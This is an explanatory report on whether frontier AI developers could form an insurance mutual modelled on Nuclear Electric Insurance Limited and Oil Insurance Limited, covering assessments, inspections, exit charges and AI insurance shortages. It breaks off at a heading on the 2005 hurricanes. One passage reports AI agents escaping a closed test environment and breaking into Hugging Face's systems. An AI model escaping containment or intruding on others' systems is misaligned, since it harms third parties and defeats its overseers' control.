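# Energy and nuclear industry mutuals as models for an insurance pool of frontier AI developers

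## What an industry mutual is and why AI developers are short of insurance

An industry mutual is an insurer owned by its customers, called members, which are all companies in one industry. US nuclear utilities own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and oil, gas and other energy companies own Oil Insurance Limited. Both can bill their members after a large loss if they don't have enough money to cover it. One proposal is that frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should set up something similar, because they cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they might need.

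Nuclear Electric and Oil Insurance mainly pay for damage to their members' own property, such as a burnt-out refinery or a reactor that has to stand idle. The AI losses that people worry about most would fall on outsiders, such as a hospital whose network an AI agent takes down or the victims of a weapon built with a model's help. An insurer can estimate the cost of replacing a refinery and knows that its owner will file the claim, but when outsiders sue, the number of claimants and the size of the awards are unknown until late in the case. The energy mutuals' record with property damage is therefore only indirect evidence of how a pool of AI developers would cope. Even US nuclear plants buy their basic insurance against outsiders' claims from a group of commercial insurers rather than from Nuclear Electric.

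### Who owns the insurer and who pays

Four kinds of insurer come up in the debate, and they differ mainly in whose money is at stake.

| | Who owns it | Who supplies the capital | Who gets the surplus | Who pays when the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurer | Usually outside shareholders | Shareholders, topped up by premiums | Shareholders | Policyholders owe nothing more; claimants may go short |
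| Captive | The one firm that it insures | That firm | That firm | That firm, if it can and will |
| Joint underwriting association | No separate owner; several commercial insurers run it together | Each insurer, for an agreed share of the risk | The same insurers | Each insurer, up to its share |
| Industry mutual | The members | Members, through premiums and past surplus | Members, often as refunds or lower premiums | Members, up to whatever extra charge the rules allow |

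A captive on its own does not spread risk. A developer that put $1 billion into one would still bear the first $1 billion of any loss, though it would have set the money aside. A joint underwriting association spreads the risk among insurers, none of which would take on the venture alone. A mutual spreads it among firms in the same industry, so a rival's accident can cost a member money long after it has paid its own premium.

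Suppose five developers each pay $100 million a year into a mutual, which holds $2 billion after four years without a claim. Its policy limit, the most it will pay under a policy for one event, is $3 billion. One member then causes $10 billion of harm, so it collects $3 billion and must find the other $7 billion itself. The mutual is $1 billion short, so it bills each of the five members $200 million. A charge like this, imposed on members after a loss by a mutual or by law, is called an assessment (insurance contracts call it a retrospective premium). The mutual could have avoided the shortfall with reinsurance, which is insurance that an insurer buys to pass on part of its own risk. It would have paid another company in advance to cover any part of a claim above $2 billion.

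Suppose the member at fault can raise only $4 billion of the $7 billion it owes. It is then judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it could cause. The victims bear the remaining $3 billion, and the threat of liability gave the firm no financial reason to guard against that part of the loss.

The insured $3 billion creates a different problem, moral hazard, which is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. The firm at fault contributes a fifth of the payout ($400 million in premiums and a $200 million assessment), and its four rivals cover the rest. It might therefore skip a month of safety testing that it would have run if it had to pay for the whole loss. Sharing the loss also gives the rivals a reason to check the firm's testing, whereas commercial policyholders have no such reason to check on one another.

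The remaining distinction is between first-party cover, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own property or income, and third-party liability cover, which pays what the policyholder owes to others it has harmed. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the UK disputes law firm Stewarts, illustrates both with a July 2026 incident in which AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face would use first-party cover to restore its data and make up for lost business, and OpenAI would need third-party liability cover if Hugging Face sued.

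On Stewarts' reading, the victim is better insured than the operator, because typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program was behind it. The operator's own cyber policy does not automatically cover attacks on others. Its policy for professional errors generally requires an alleged wrongful act, so a claimant has to identify something the operator did or failed to do, which is difficult when software acted on its own.

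### How much cover developers can buy

The best-known figure dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*, said OpenAI was considering self-insurance out of roughly $60 billion of investors' money. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that a second person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower than $300 million, although everyone agreed that it fell far short of the legal claims. In the same article, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers were reluctant because they cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes many linked losses at once.

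Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case that involved no rogue system and no injured person. OpenAI's entire reported cover would have paid a fifth of that. It is unclear how much of the settlement insurers paid. EconoFact reports only that Anthropic was using some of its own funds, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports only that insurance did not pay for all of it.

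Products built for AI risk are smaller still. By autumn 2026 the reinsurer Munich Re offered a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the top of the specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. Newer products mostly serve buyers other than frontier developers. For example, the insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents from January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

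The biggest AI companies seem willing to pay for more insurance than they can get. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that they would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Other specialists told the same newspaper that the largest developers' potential liabilities run to tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Lewin-Smith and these specialists all sell AI insurance, which is a reason to discount their estimates somewhat. Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage arm of Marsh, also saw too little capacity to cover every risk that the AI boom creates, but said that this was changing.

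### Exclusions in ordinary policies

While the specialist market stayed small, ordinary insurers prepared to withdraw. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), one of these forms applies to commercial general liability policies, the basic protection that businesses carry against claims by outsiders. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.

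Insurers began filing the forms with state regulators a month later. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level records across 49 states and the District of Columbia up to July 31, 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* instead gives 2,369 as the number of exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies. One of the two accounts is probably wrong about what the figure measures, so the total of about 4,000 filings is safer to rely on than any figure for exclusions in force. That total presumably counts an insurer's form once for every state where it was filed. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed in 2026, and cites a report by The Information that state commissioners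 had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

The 4,078 records are less relevant to frontier developers than one might expect from their number, because 3,955 of them concern kinds of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly carry. A filing also only gives an insurer the option to apply an exclusion, which it may never do. AIG said that it had no plans to apply the exclusions it had asked for, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Marsh told insurers that if they imposed the exclusions, it would advise clients to look elsewhere.

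AI developers are still affected indirectly, because a business whose own insurer no longer pays for AI damage has more reason to pursue the company that made the model. Contracts then determine who bears the loss. CSIS points to caps on vendors' liability, which shift losses to the businesses that deploy AI and from them to consumers. But Sellers found uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses without limit) in Anthropic's prospectus.

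### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic gave the plainest statement of the shortage by a developer in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026. A US company files this document before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any one insurer has the means or the knowledge to cover, and that the same might be true of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (reproduced in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also called the market for AI-specific cover "nascent and evolving" (quoted in National Law Review) and warned that it might be unable to insure certain AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

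The warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida specialist in share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of. A warning in a prospectus also helps protect a company if shareholders later sue. Anthropic put no dollar figure on the catastrophe or on the industry's capacity. Still, the warning fits what brokers and insurers had been telling reporters for a year, and it comes from a buyer of insurance.

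Anthropic's finances show that an insurance pool would matter for liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars. The company amended its filing on November 10 and, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees from the share offering and a parallel private sale. That is more than fifty times the copyright settlement, and enough to survive a good deal of ordinary litigation without an insurer. But Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Its operating margin in the latest quarter was minus 3 percent. A liability in the tens of billions could therefore leave even a company worth a trillion dollars on paper unable to pay promptly, or at all.

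Developers also depend on property that is hard to insure in full, and here the comparison with the energy mutuals is much closer. The largest data centres can be worth $20 billion to $30 billion at a single location, and S&P Global analyst Charles-Marie Delpuech expects that insurers' limited capacity will prevent them from being fully covered. Insurers are nonetheless competing for this business, which Aon has called their "biggest ever opportunity". A mutual for data centres could borrow much from Nuclear Electric and Oil Insurance. It would not cover harm that AI systems cause to third parties, and because developers rent much of their computing, many of its natural members would be landlords and cloud companies.

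### Money and safety as separate questions

Trout, who works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks whether the supply of AI insurance will meet demand and how insurance will affect the technology's safety. Both questions also apply to a mutual, which could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

A mutual adds no capital beyond what its members and their reinsurers already have, but it can make members pay for losses they did not cause. In the invented case above, $2.4 billion of the $3 billion payout came from firms that had done nothing wrong, and the victims could not have reached that money without the mutual. Whether real developers could offer one another enough cover to matter depends on how many join, how much each could pay at short notice, and whether the event that ruins one member also damages the rest.

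A pool could raise a lot of money and still make its members more careless, a problem known as moral hazard. A pool with a low policy limit might do more for safety if it refused to cover anyone who failed an inspection. The Journal's article describes a modest version of this in the commercial market, where insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a system is to make errors, so even a small policy involves something like an audit. CSIS is less hopeful, saying that insurers currently cannot tell which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards it claims to have exist. An insurer owned by developers might have better engineers and, if its members allowed it, better access.

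Better access could also backfire. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety problem reported internally to deny executives cover against personal liability. He offered this as a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement, but it could equally teach managers to keep problems out of writing. Some industry officials want a federal backstop for the worst losses, and CSIS thinks Congress should prepare one. A backstop would provide money but not inspections, and CSIS recommends licensing independent organisations to do the checking.

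## Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited: membership, assessments and inspections

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited insures essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States, according to AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers. It can bill its members after a large loss. It can also inspect their plants, and charge a member more or suspend its cover if a plant falls short. A mutual for AI developers would need similar powers to reduce accidents as well as pay for them.

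### Origins and cover

Utilities set up Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1973 to insure their plants against damage. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and its owner had to pay for a long clean-up and for replacement electricity. Utilities founded Nuclear Electric in 1980, at first to cover the cost of replacement power. They later also bought property insurance from it to supplement their Nuclear Mutual coverage. One plant had this arrangement, according to an old filing made public by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2018), which licenses US plants. The two mutuals merged in 1997.

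Members buy this insurance partly because the NRC requires each working plant to carry about $1 billion of cover for its own site. RadWaste Monitor's *Vermont Yankee Insurance Drops From $1B to $50M* (2016) reported that the NRC let one owner cut its cover to $50 million after its plant had closed.

Plants also report their cover to the NRC every year. The South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors near Bay City, has at times attached the whole contract. Clark's *Errata* (2015), a letter from the operator's finance manager, contains the primary policy for the year from April 1, 2014. (The operator had first sent in the 2013 version by mistake.)

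That policy pays for sudden, accidental damage to the plant, after a deductible of $2.5 million in most cases. It also pays the owner's costs of protecting public health after such an accident, including decontamination, and tops up the fund for dismantling a reactor that a serious accident has permanently closed. Nuclear Electric sells separate cover for the cost of a long outage. The policy excludes wear and tear, corrosion and the cost of fixing faulty workmanship.

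The property policy also excludes damages owed to outsiders, which plants insure under the federal Price-Anderson Act, starting with a policy from the commercial group American Nuclear Insurers. But the property policy still gives outsiders some protection, because once the expected cost of making the site safe exceeds $100 million, Nuclear Electric generally has to pay that cost before it pays for the owner's damaged equipment.

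### Joining, and staying a member

A utility becomes a member by buying a policy, and the contract doesn't provide for a separate vote on admission. The policy's conditions limit who can join. The plant must meet Nuclear Electric's minimum technical standards, and the company must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, and either be creditworthy or put up security.

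Nuclear Electric uses the institute's judgements to set premiums. If the institute puts a plant in category five, its worst rating, the member must tell Nuclear Electric within seven days and then pays a higher premium. If the institute suspends or expels the member, the insurance ends automatically unless Nuclear Electric hears about it within five business days. The penalty is therefore harsher for concealing the loss of membership than for the loss itself, although the board can still cancel the policy after it hears.

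The board can cancel any policy on 60 days' notice, and the contract does not limit the grounds. This threat is stronger than an ordinary insurer's because a plant that lost its policy would still have to meet the NRC's insurance mandate, and Nuclear Electric has almost no rivals. An AI mutual would have much less power over its members if developers could legally operate without insurance. Nothing in the contract or in AM Best's assessment indicates that Nuclear Electric has ever expelled a plant, and the threat of cancellation may be effective enough that it rarely needs to.

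Members bear the risk that Nuclear Electric itself could fail. It is licensed only in Bermuda and Delaware, and its contract states that members would not be protected by any US guaranty fund, which pays claims when an insurer fails. They rely instead on the mutual's savings and reinsurance and, if those run out, on one another.

### Inspections and penalties

Nuclear Electric may inspect a plant at any reasonable time, using its own staff or people it hires. AM Best mentions a panel of employed and contract nuclear engineers. The contract gives other members no right to inspect the plant themselves.

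The inspectors work from Nuclear Electric's loss control standards, which are procedures and technical requirements meant to prevent losses. Some of the standards are "SHALL requirements", minimum conditions that the property must meet to be insurable.

If an inspector finds that a plant's fire pumps deliver too little water to meet a SHALL requirement, Nuclear Electric can send the plant a letter imposing a specific surcharge and a higher deductible, which normally take effect on the 31st day after the letter. Before then, the plant can repair the pumps, ask for an exemption or give up the part of its cover that depends on them. If it asks for an exemption, the penalties are suspended until there is a decision. If the request is refused, they apply retroactively, even to an accident that happened while the request was pending, so a plant gains nothing by asking merely to delay.

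Nuclear Electric can also suspend cover for the pumps and for any damage that working pumps would have prevented or reduced. If a fire follows, the member must show that the condition of the pumps did not contribute to that damage before it can collect. This reversal of the burden of proof matters because the cause of an industrial accident is often hard to establish. It would matter at least as much for AI, where an insurer might struggle to prove that a skipped test led to a particular failure.

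The procedure is quicker for a dangerous condition. Nuclear Electric can ask the member to take equipment out of service without delay and, if the member refuses, can suspend the relevant cover immediately by written notice. It can also suspend cover when the NRC orders a reactor to shut down or suspends its licence. A member still has to pay assessments for other members' accidents while its own cover is suspended.

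Under an endorsement to its policy, South Texas has no fire cover for combustible trailers and sheds that do not meet the SHALL requirements, or for several named buildings, such as an oil store, a solvent store and a laboratory. A member can therefore decide that bringing a shed up to the requirements is not worth the expense, provided that it alone bears the risk of fire there.

The financial penalties seem to have become more explicit over time. In the plant's 2006 policy, sent to the NRC with Hyde's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2007), the equivalent clause is short and headed "Inspection and Suspension", and the defined terms include neither SHALL requirements nor premium adjustments. Nuclear Electric may already have been charging for poor compliance through its rating rules, but by 2014 it had written the power to do so into the contract.

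The contract sets out what Nuclear Electric may do to a careless member, but not how often it does so or how much it charges. The amounts of the surcharges are in a separate rating manual. Nuclear Electric also disclaims any responsibility for safety. It inspects solely for insurance purposes, does not warrant that a plant is safe or complies with the law, and has no duty to inspect at all. These terms protect it against a claim that it missed a fault, and they mean that its inspections are not a safety certificate for the public.

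Members have more influence over disputes than ordinary policyholders. Their representatives drafted the contract, so it drops the usual rule that a court reads an unclear clause against the insurer. A member that disagrees with Nuclear Electric can insist on taking the case to a panel of employees from other members, normally five, who give a nonbinding written opinion. If the panel doesn't resolve the dispute, it goes to binding arbitration. Other members may read the arbitrators' decision with proprietary information removed, but the proceedings are otherwise confidential.

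### How an assessment works

The board alone decides whether to impose an assessment, and it may collect only what it needs to cover losses from a given policy year. Each member pays in proportion to its premium, including any surcharge for poor compliance. A member whose plant fails inspection therefore pays both a higher premium and a larger share of a partial assessment, though the surcharge does not raise the maximum assessment stated in its policy.

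Members have 20 business days to pay an assessment. If one of them doesn't, the board can bill the others again without first pursuing the defaulter, but no member ever has to pay more than its own maximum. The defaulter loses its policy if it still has not paid 15 days after a formal warning. Nuclear Electric can also bill members that have since cancelled their insurance. For example, it could bill South Texas for an accident in June 2014 until the spring of 2021, six years after the policy year ended.

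The maximum is the annual premium times a number called the "multiple" in the policy. The South Texas policies for 2006 and 2014 allow a comparison.

| South Texas primary policy | From October 2006 | From April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $1.963 million | $4.785 million |
| Multiple | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum assessment | $19.63 million | $47.85 million |
| Policy limit | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
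| Maximum assessment as a share of the limit | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Number of such policies whose assessments would fund one full-limit loss | about 25 | about 31 |

In 2014, South Texas could receive up to $1.5 billion for its own accident and would owe at most $47.85 million for accidents at other members' plants. Its premiums alone would have taken more than 300 years to cover one full-limit loss. The arrangement works because many plants share the cost. Five equal members with the same limit would each have to pay $300 million to fund one such loss, more than six times South Texas's maximum assessment.

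Duke Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the utility's accounts, counts 95 licensed commercial reactors in the United States. If each pair of reactors were insured under a policy like the 2014 one, their owners would together owe at most about $2.3 billion on these primary policies, enough to cover one and a half full-limit losses. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because premiums differ between plants and the reactor count is more recent than the premium.

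The plant has since reported its limits but not its premium. According to Werner's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2022), South Texas had $1.5 billion of primary cover for nuclear accidents, $1 billion for other accidents, and $1.25 billion more under an excess policy. Its total for a nuclear accident was $2.75 billion, the same as Hyde reported for 2006, when the plant held a small primary policy and two excess policies. The primary limit tripled, then, more because the layers were rearranged than because protection increased. The $47.85 million is also only part of what South Texas could owe, because excess policies can carry assessments of their own.

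### Disasters that strike several plants

Nuclear Electric limits its exposure to losses that strike several members at once or from the same cause. If a single flood, earthquake, windstorm or release of radioactivity damages several plants, the mutual pays them no more in total than the highest limit on any of their policies. Two plants that each lost $1.5 billion in the same hurricane would get $750 million each. For all acts of terrorism within a twelve-month period, the mutual pays at most $3.24 billion plus whatever it recovers from reinsurers and others. This cap does not apply to acts that the government certifies under the federal terrorism insurance programme.

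These clauses protect the mutual's solvency by leaving members short of money in the years when many of them need it. Utilities can accept that more easily than most, since hurricanes and earthquakes are regional and plants are far apart. A fault in software that several AI developers use would not be confined to one region, so such a clause would apply to the loss they most need to insure.

The mutual also gains time by paying in instalments. When a serious nuclear accident closes a reactor for good, the owner may choose a payout based on the reactor's value instead of claiming for the damage item by item. Nuclear Electric then pays at most $350 million a year for the first five years, apart from spending on public safety. A utility that has lost a reactor can probably wait for its money, but third parties injured by an AI system would find waiting much harder.

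### Reserves and credit

In its mission statement, Nuclear Electric (2025) commits to keeping enough resources to pay for two policy-limit losses. At the 2022 limits for South Texas, two such losses would total $5.5 billion. Members do not have to provide all of this money, because commercial insurers reinsure Nuclear Electric's US property risks through a pool run by American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which also sells plants their liability cover.

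In June 2026, AM Best affirmed the mutual's rating of A (Excellent), raised the outlook from stable to positive, and put the strength of its balance sheet in the top category even after stress tests. It called operating performance "marginal" because a few very large claims can ruin a year. In most years, though, the mutual makes money on its insurance before refunds to members. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reported an earlier review in which AM Best attributed the weakness to dependence on one market and two main products, and considered this unavoidable for a mutual that serves a single industry.

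If a loss used up too much of its funds, Nuclear Electric could stop paying refunds, so members would lose money without being billed. It could also borrow, and the contract lets it give lenders the right to collect assessments. Borrowing would get cash to the damaged plant before the other members had paid.

Members must keep an investment-grade credit rating or provide security, to help ensure that they can pay assessments. Acceptable forms of security include a bank's letter of credit, a financial guarantee, insurance against the assessment itself and a cash deposit. The board may ask for security at its discretion, and the member then has 20 business days to arrange it. Constellation's *Commitments and Contingencies* reports that the company, a large owner of reactors, had a maximum annual obligation of about $297 million. If that is ten times its annual premium, it implies premiums of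 roughly $30 million a year.

Constellation also states that Nuclear Electric has not imposed an assessment since 1973, and AM Best said in 2026 that the mutual had never used this right. This is a good record, but it is poor evidence of how members would respond to an assessment, because premiums, investment income and reinsurance have been enough for more than fifty years. The credit rule makes prompt payment likely, and AM Best counts the ability to call on members in the mutual's favor. But a rating describes a company before an accident, and a disaster bad enough to exhaust Nuclear Electric's funds might also shut other members' reactors and weaken their credit. The record therefore supports building up reserves more strongly than it supports expecting a thinly funded AI mutual to cover a large loss by assessing its members.

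### The Crystal River claim

Nuclear Electric's largest payout followed an accident during a member's construction project. In autumn 2009 Progress Energy Florida shut its Crystal River reactor, north of Tampa, to refuel it and replace its steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to turn water into steam. The company was also raising the reactor's power by 20 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *Duke gives up on Crystal River*. To replace the steam generators, workers had to cut an opening in the containment, the thick concrete building around the reactor. Power Magazine reported that the outer layer of the concrete wall separated from the rest during this work.

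Progress then tried to repair the wall, but the work led to new cracks in other parts of it in 2011. In a January 2012 settlement with Florida's Office of Public Counsel and others, the company agreed to seek the repair costs from Nuclear Electric before asking its customers for any remainder, according to ENR's *Progress Energy Reaches Tentative Settlement on Crystal River Repairs*. By then the claim was in dispute. Insurance Insider's *US nuclear mutual in $1.9bn battle* (2012) called it possibly the largest in the mutual's history and described the mutual's future direction as unclear.

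Duke Energy inherited the problem through its merger with Progress. Its engineers concluded in late 2012 that a repair was possible but might cost far more and take far longer than planned. Insurance Journal (2013) put the estimates at between $1 billion and $3.4 billion. On February 5, 2013, Duke Energy announced in *Crystal River Nuclear Plant to Be Retired* (2013) that it would close the plant permanently and had accepted a mediator's proposal to settle with the insurer. Nuclear Electric had already paid $305 million and would pay another $530 million, for a total of $835 million, or 44 percent of the $1.9 billion in Insurance Insider's headline.

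Neither side explained publicly why that was the right amount. If the earlier contract was worded like the 2014 one, Nuclear Electric might have based arguments on several of its terms. The 2014 contract covers only sudden and unforeseeable accidents and excludes the cost of correcting faulty workmanship. Its limit applies to each accident, so the amount owed could have depended heavily on whether the cracks of 2009 and 2011 were one accident or two.

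Representatives of Duke's customers accused the company before Florida's utility regulator of hiding its dealings with the mutual, and demanded the chance to examine whether it had pursued the largest possible payout. They had reason to worry, because three of Duke's utilities belong to Nuclear Electric. Duke was pressing a claim against an insurer that it partly owned, and customers would pay some of whatever the insurer did not. A mutual of AI developers could create a similar conflict between a member and the people its system had harmed.

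Florida's regulator approved the final division of costs in October 2013 by four votes to one. According to Nuclear Street's *Florida Settlement Sets Ratepayer Share of Crystal River, Levy Nuclear Costs* (2013), Nuclear Electric paid $835 million, Duke and its shareholders paid $295 million, and customers paid the remaining $270 million. The mutual therefore bore about 60 percent of the $1.4 billion total, while Duke, the company responsible for the project, bore about 21 percent. The total probably leaves out much of what the plant's owner had invested in it, since Utility Dive reported that Duke would also try to recover $1.65 billion of investments from customers. Nuclear Electric's money also went to customers, through lower electricity bills.

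Nuclear Electric paid the whole settlement without charging the other members an assessment. They still indirectly bore most of whatever cost reinsurers did not cover, because the money came from funds that could otherwise have paid for refunds or the next accident. The mutual absorbed a claim that had put its future in question, although it paid less than half of the reported amount and took more than three years to settle.

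The timing suggests that NEIL also changed its terms. The coverage section of the 2006 South Texas policy contains no special limit for construction work. The 2014 policy caps cover at $50 million for each major project on a list that begins with steam generator replacement. The cap applies to any damage that the project causes and to damage that would not have happened without it, unless a natural hazard was responsible or the member can show that the cause was unrelated. Spending to protect public health is exempt from the cap. If Crystal River happened again under these terms, the owner would receive at most $50 million for the damage under its primary policy, about 6 percent of what Duke received.

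The cap deals with moral hazard by leaving most of the risk of a major project with the member that chooses to undertake it. This is cheaper than sending inspectors to supervise every project, and it does not depend on what they notice. The cap suits nuclear plants, which produce electricity most of the time and rarely replace a steam generator. For frontier AI developers, training and releasing new models is the main business as well as a main source of danger, so a cap on losses from major projects would remove much of the cover they would join a mutual to get.

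## Oil Insurance Limited and the energy companies' liability mutuals

Oil Insurance Limited routinely bills its members after losses, because most of what they pay each year is repayment of earlier claims. Nuclear Electric has never billed its members after a loss, so Oil Insurance Limited's history is better evidence of how companies behave when they have to pay for one another's accidents. Roughly a quarter of Oil Insurance Limited's members left after it lost about $4 billion in 2004 and 2005.

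Sixteen oil companies founded Oil Insurance Limited in Bermuda in December 1971, according to HMRC's *Oil Taxation Manual*, the UK tax authority's internal guide. Commercial insurers had cut back on cover for property, runaway wells and pollution, and the founders wanted protection against the catastrophic losses that were hardest to insure. The mutual later admitted miners, chemical companies and electric utilities. It renamed itself Everen after about fifty years, according to The Royal Gazette's *Climate activist attack on Bermuda's Everen*.

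Oil Insurance mainly covers physical damage and the cost of regaining control of wells. It doesn't cover lost income, and the only significant third-party liability it covers is for pollution. To be covered, a pollution release since 2006 generally has to be sudden and accidental, and the member has to discover it within 40 days and report it within 120. An AI mutual with similar deadlines wouldn't cover a harm that took a year to notice.

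### Joining

Marsh's *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013), which the broker wrote for prospective members, gives the fullest account of the rules. An applicant had to earn at least half of its revenue from energy operations or devote at least half of its assets to them. It also needed an investment-grade credit rating and gross assets of at least $1 billion at original cost. An unrated applicant could undergo a financial review instead and might have to post security.

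Oil Insurance also asked for a ten-year loss history, with details of every loss above $5 million, and a record of "world-class" health, environmental and safety standards. It discouraged companies with only one site because their risks were not spread widely enough. Management, rather than the other members, approved each application and could restrict the cover it offered. A new member then bought one share for $10,000 and gained voting rights gradually as it paid premiums and stayed in the mutual.

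Oil Insurance Limited seems to have kept the thresholds for size and credit. It repeated both in a later press release, after it had raised its policy limit from $300 million to $400 million.

### How the premium plan works

Oil Insurance calculates premiums with a formula rather than negotiating them. The formula starts with the assets on each member's audited balance sheet. Members divide those assets by type of business, such as refining, pipelines or offshore production, and the mutual multiplies each part by a weight for that business's risk. The mutual also adjusts the premium for the size of the member's deductible.

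The weights can greatly affect what a member pays. In 2013 a company with $1 billion of offshore assets could join, but if it wanted the full $300 million limit, Oil Insurance treated it as having $3 billion. The offshore weight raised that to about $5 billion, so the company paid about five times what its balance sheet alone would imply. It could instead accept a limit of $100 million, a tenth of its assets.

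Oil Insurance charges each member a percentage of the year's pooled losses equal to its share of all members' weighted assets that year. The member pays in five equal annual instalments. For example, if pooled losses are $400 million in a year when a member has 2 percent of the weighted assets, the member owes $8 million, or $1.6 million a year for five years.

That percentage is fixed, so a member can't reduce what it owes the pool for a past loss by selling assets. If the member sells half of its assets the following year, it still pays $1.6 million a year for the old loss. If the pool then has another $400 million loss while the member's share is 1 percent, the member owes a further $4 million, and its annual bill rises to $2.4 million while the instalments overlap.

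New members have no share in earlier losses, so the formula alone would charge them nothing at first. Oil Insurance therefore charges them a premium based on the losses it expects in the year they join, and replaces a fifth of that premium each year with the ordinary charge.

A Nuclear Electric member owes at most ten times its annual premium for a policy year, but an Oil Insurance member owes its percentage of whatever the pool has lost. Oil Insurance's members are therefore protected mainly by the limits on what it pays out.

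The $8 million in the example applies only if members pool the whole loss. Under the 2013 rules they had to pool only 60 percent of it, which would have cost this member $4.8 million. Each member chose how to handle the remaining 40 percent of its own losses. Marsh works through the options for a member with $260 million of property damage and a $10 million deductible.

| What the member chose for the other 40% | Oil Insurance pays | The member repays on its own loss | The member's cost, before its share of pooled losses |
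|---|---|---|---|
| Pool it too, for an extra premium | $250 million | Nothing | $10 million |
| Retrospective plan | $250 million | $100 million, over five years | $110 million |
| Keep the risk | $150 million | Nothing | $110 million |

Oil Insurance uses "retrospective premium" more narrowly than most insurers, to mean what a member repays on its own losses. A member on the retrospective plan pays as much as if it had kept the risk, but it receives $100 million immediately and repays $20 million a year. This is an interest-free loan, since members repay a dollar of premium for each dollar of loss. Oil Insurance bears the risk that a member fails before repaying. According to Bermuda Re+ILS (2019), shareholders voted to restrict the plan to investment-grade members from that year.

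Like Nuclear Electric, Oil Insurance limits the total it pays all members for one event. In 2013 this limit was $900 million. If an earthquake had caused five members to claim $300 million each, the claims would have totaled $1.5 billion. Oil Insurance would have reduced them proportionally and paid each member $180 million, even though each policy covered $300 million. The limits for named Atlantic storms were lower, at $150 million for each member and $750 million for all members together.

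### Leaving

A member could leave at the end of any year if it gave notice by September 30. It then had to pay the uncollected part of its share of all past losses, plus anything it still owed on its own losses under the retrospective plan. This was roughly what it would have paid over the next five years if it had stayed. In the earlier example, a member that left after paying one $1.6 million instalment would owe the remaining $6.4 million at once.

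A mutual that bills members for losses after they occur could not survive long without such a charge on departing members. Suppose fifty equal members owe $1 billion for past losses, or $20 million each. If ten could leave without paying, the other forty would owe $25 million each and have more reason to leave too. The company whose accident caused the loss would have the strongest reason, because it could collect its claim and leave without paying its share.

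The exit charge also helps the mutual's finances while members stay. Auditors typically require members to record the potential charge in their accounts, and both S&P and Bermuda's insurance regulator have given Oil Insurance credit for the amounts owed when judging its capital. The mutual can therefore count money its members still hold, as long as they remain able to pay it. For this reason, a member whose credit rating fell too low had to post security or pay its premium annually, and any member with more than 30 percent of a pool had to put up collateral. In a mutual of only five AI developers, the largest could easily exceed that share.

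The exit charge recovers only losses that have already happened, so a company could still join for one unusually dangerous year, such as the year it installed an offshore platform, and pay little to leave if no member had an accident. A minimum membership period would make it share other members' risks for long enough to earn that protection.

HMRC's manual describes a minimum commitment of five years, but Marsh wrote in 2013 that there was no long-term commitment. The five-year commitment was probably an older rule, because the manual also describes limits on joint ventures that no longer applied in 2013. By then, Oil Insurance discouraged short memberships by charging new members for expected losses from the start and generally not letting them change their cover for three years.

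A departing member also gave up most of its protection for unpaid claims. It could report claims for another five years but recover no more than its notional share of the mutual's assets on dissolution. These terms may be tolerable for a fire, which the owner notices immediately, but they would be much worse for an AI developer, since people harmed by its model might sue years later.

### The 2005 hurricanes

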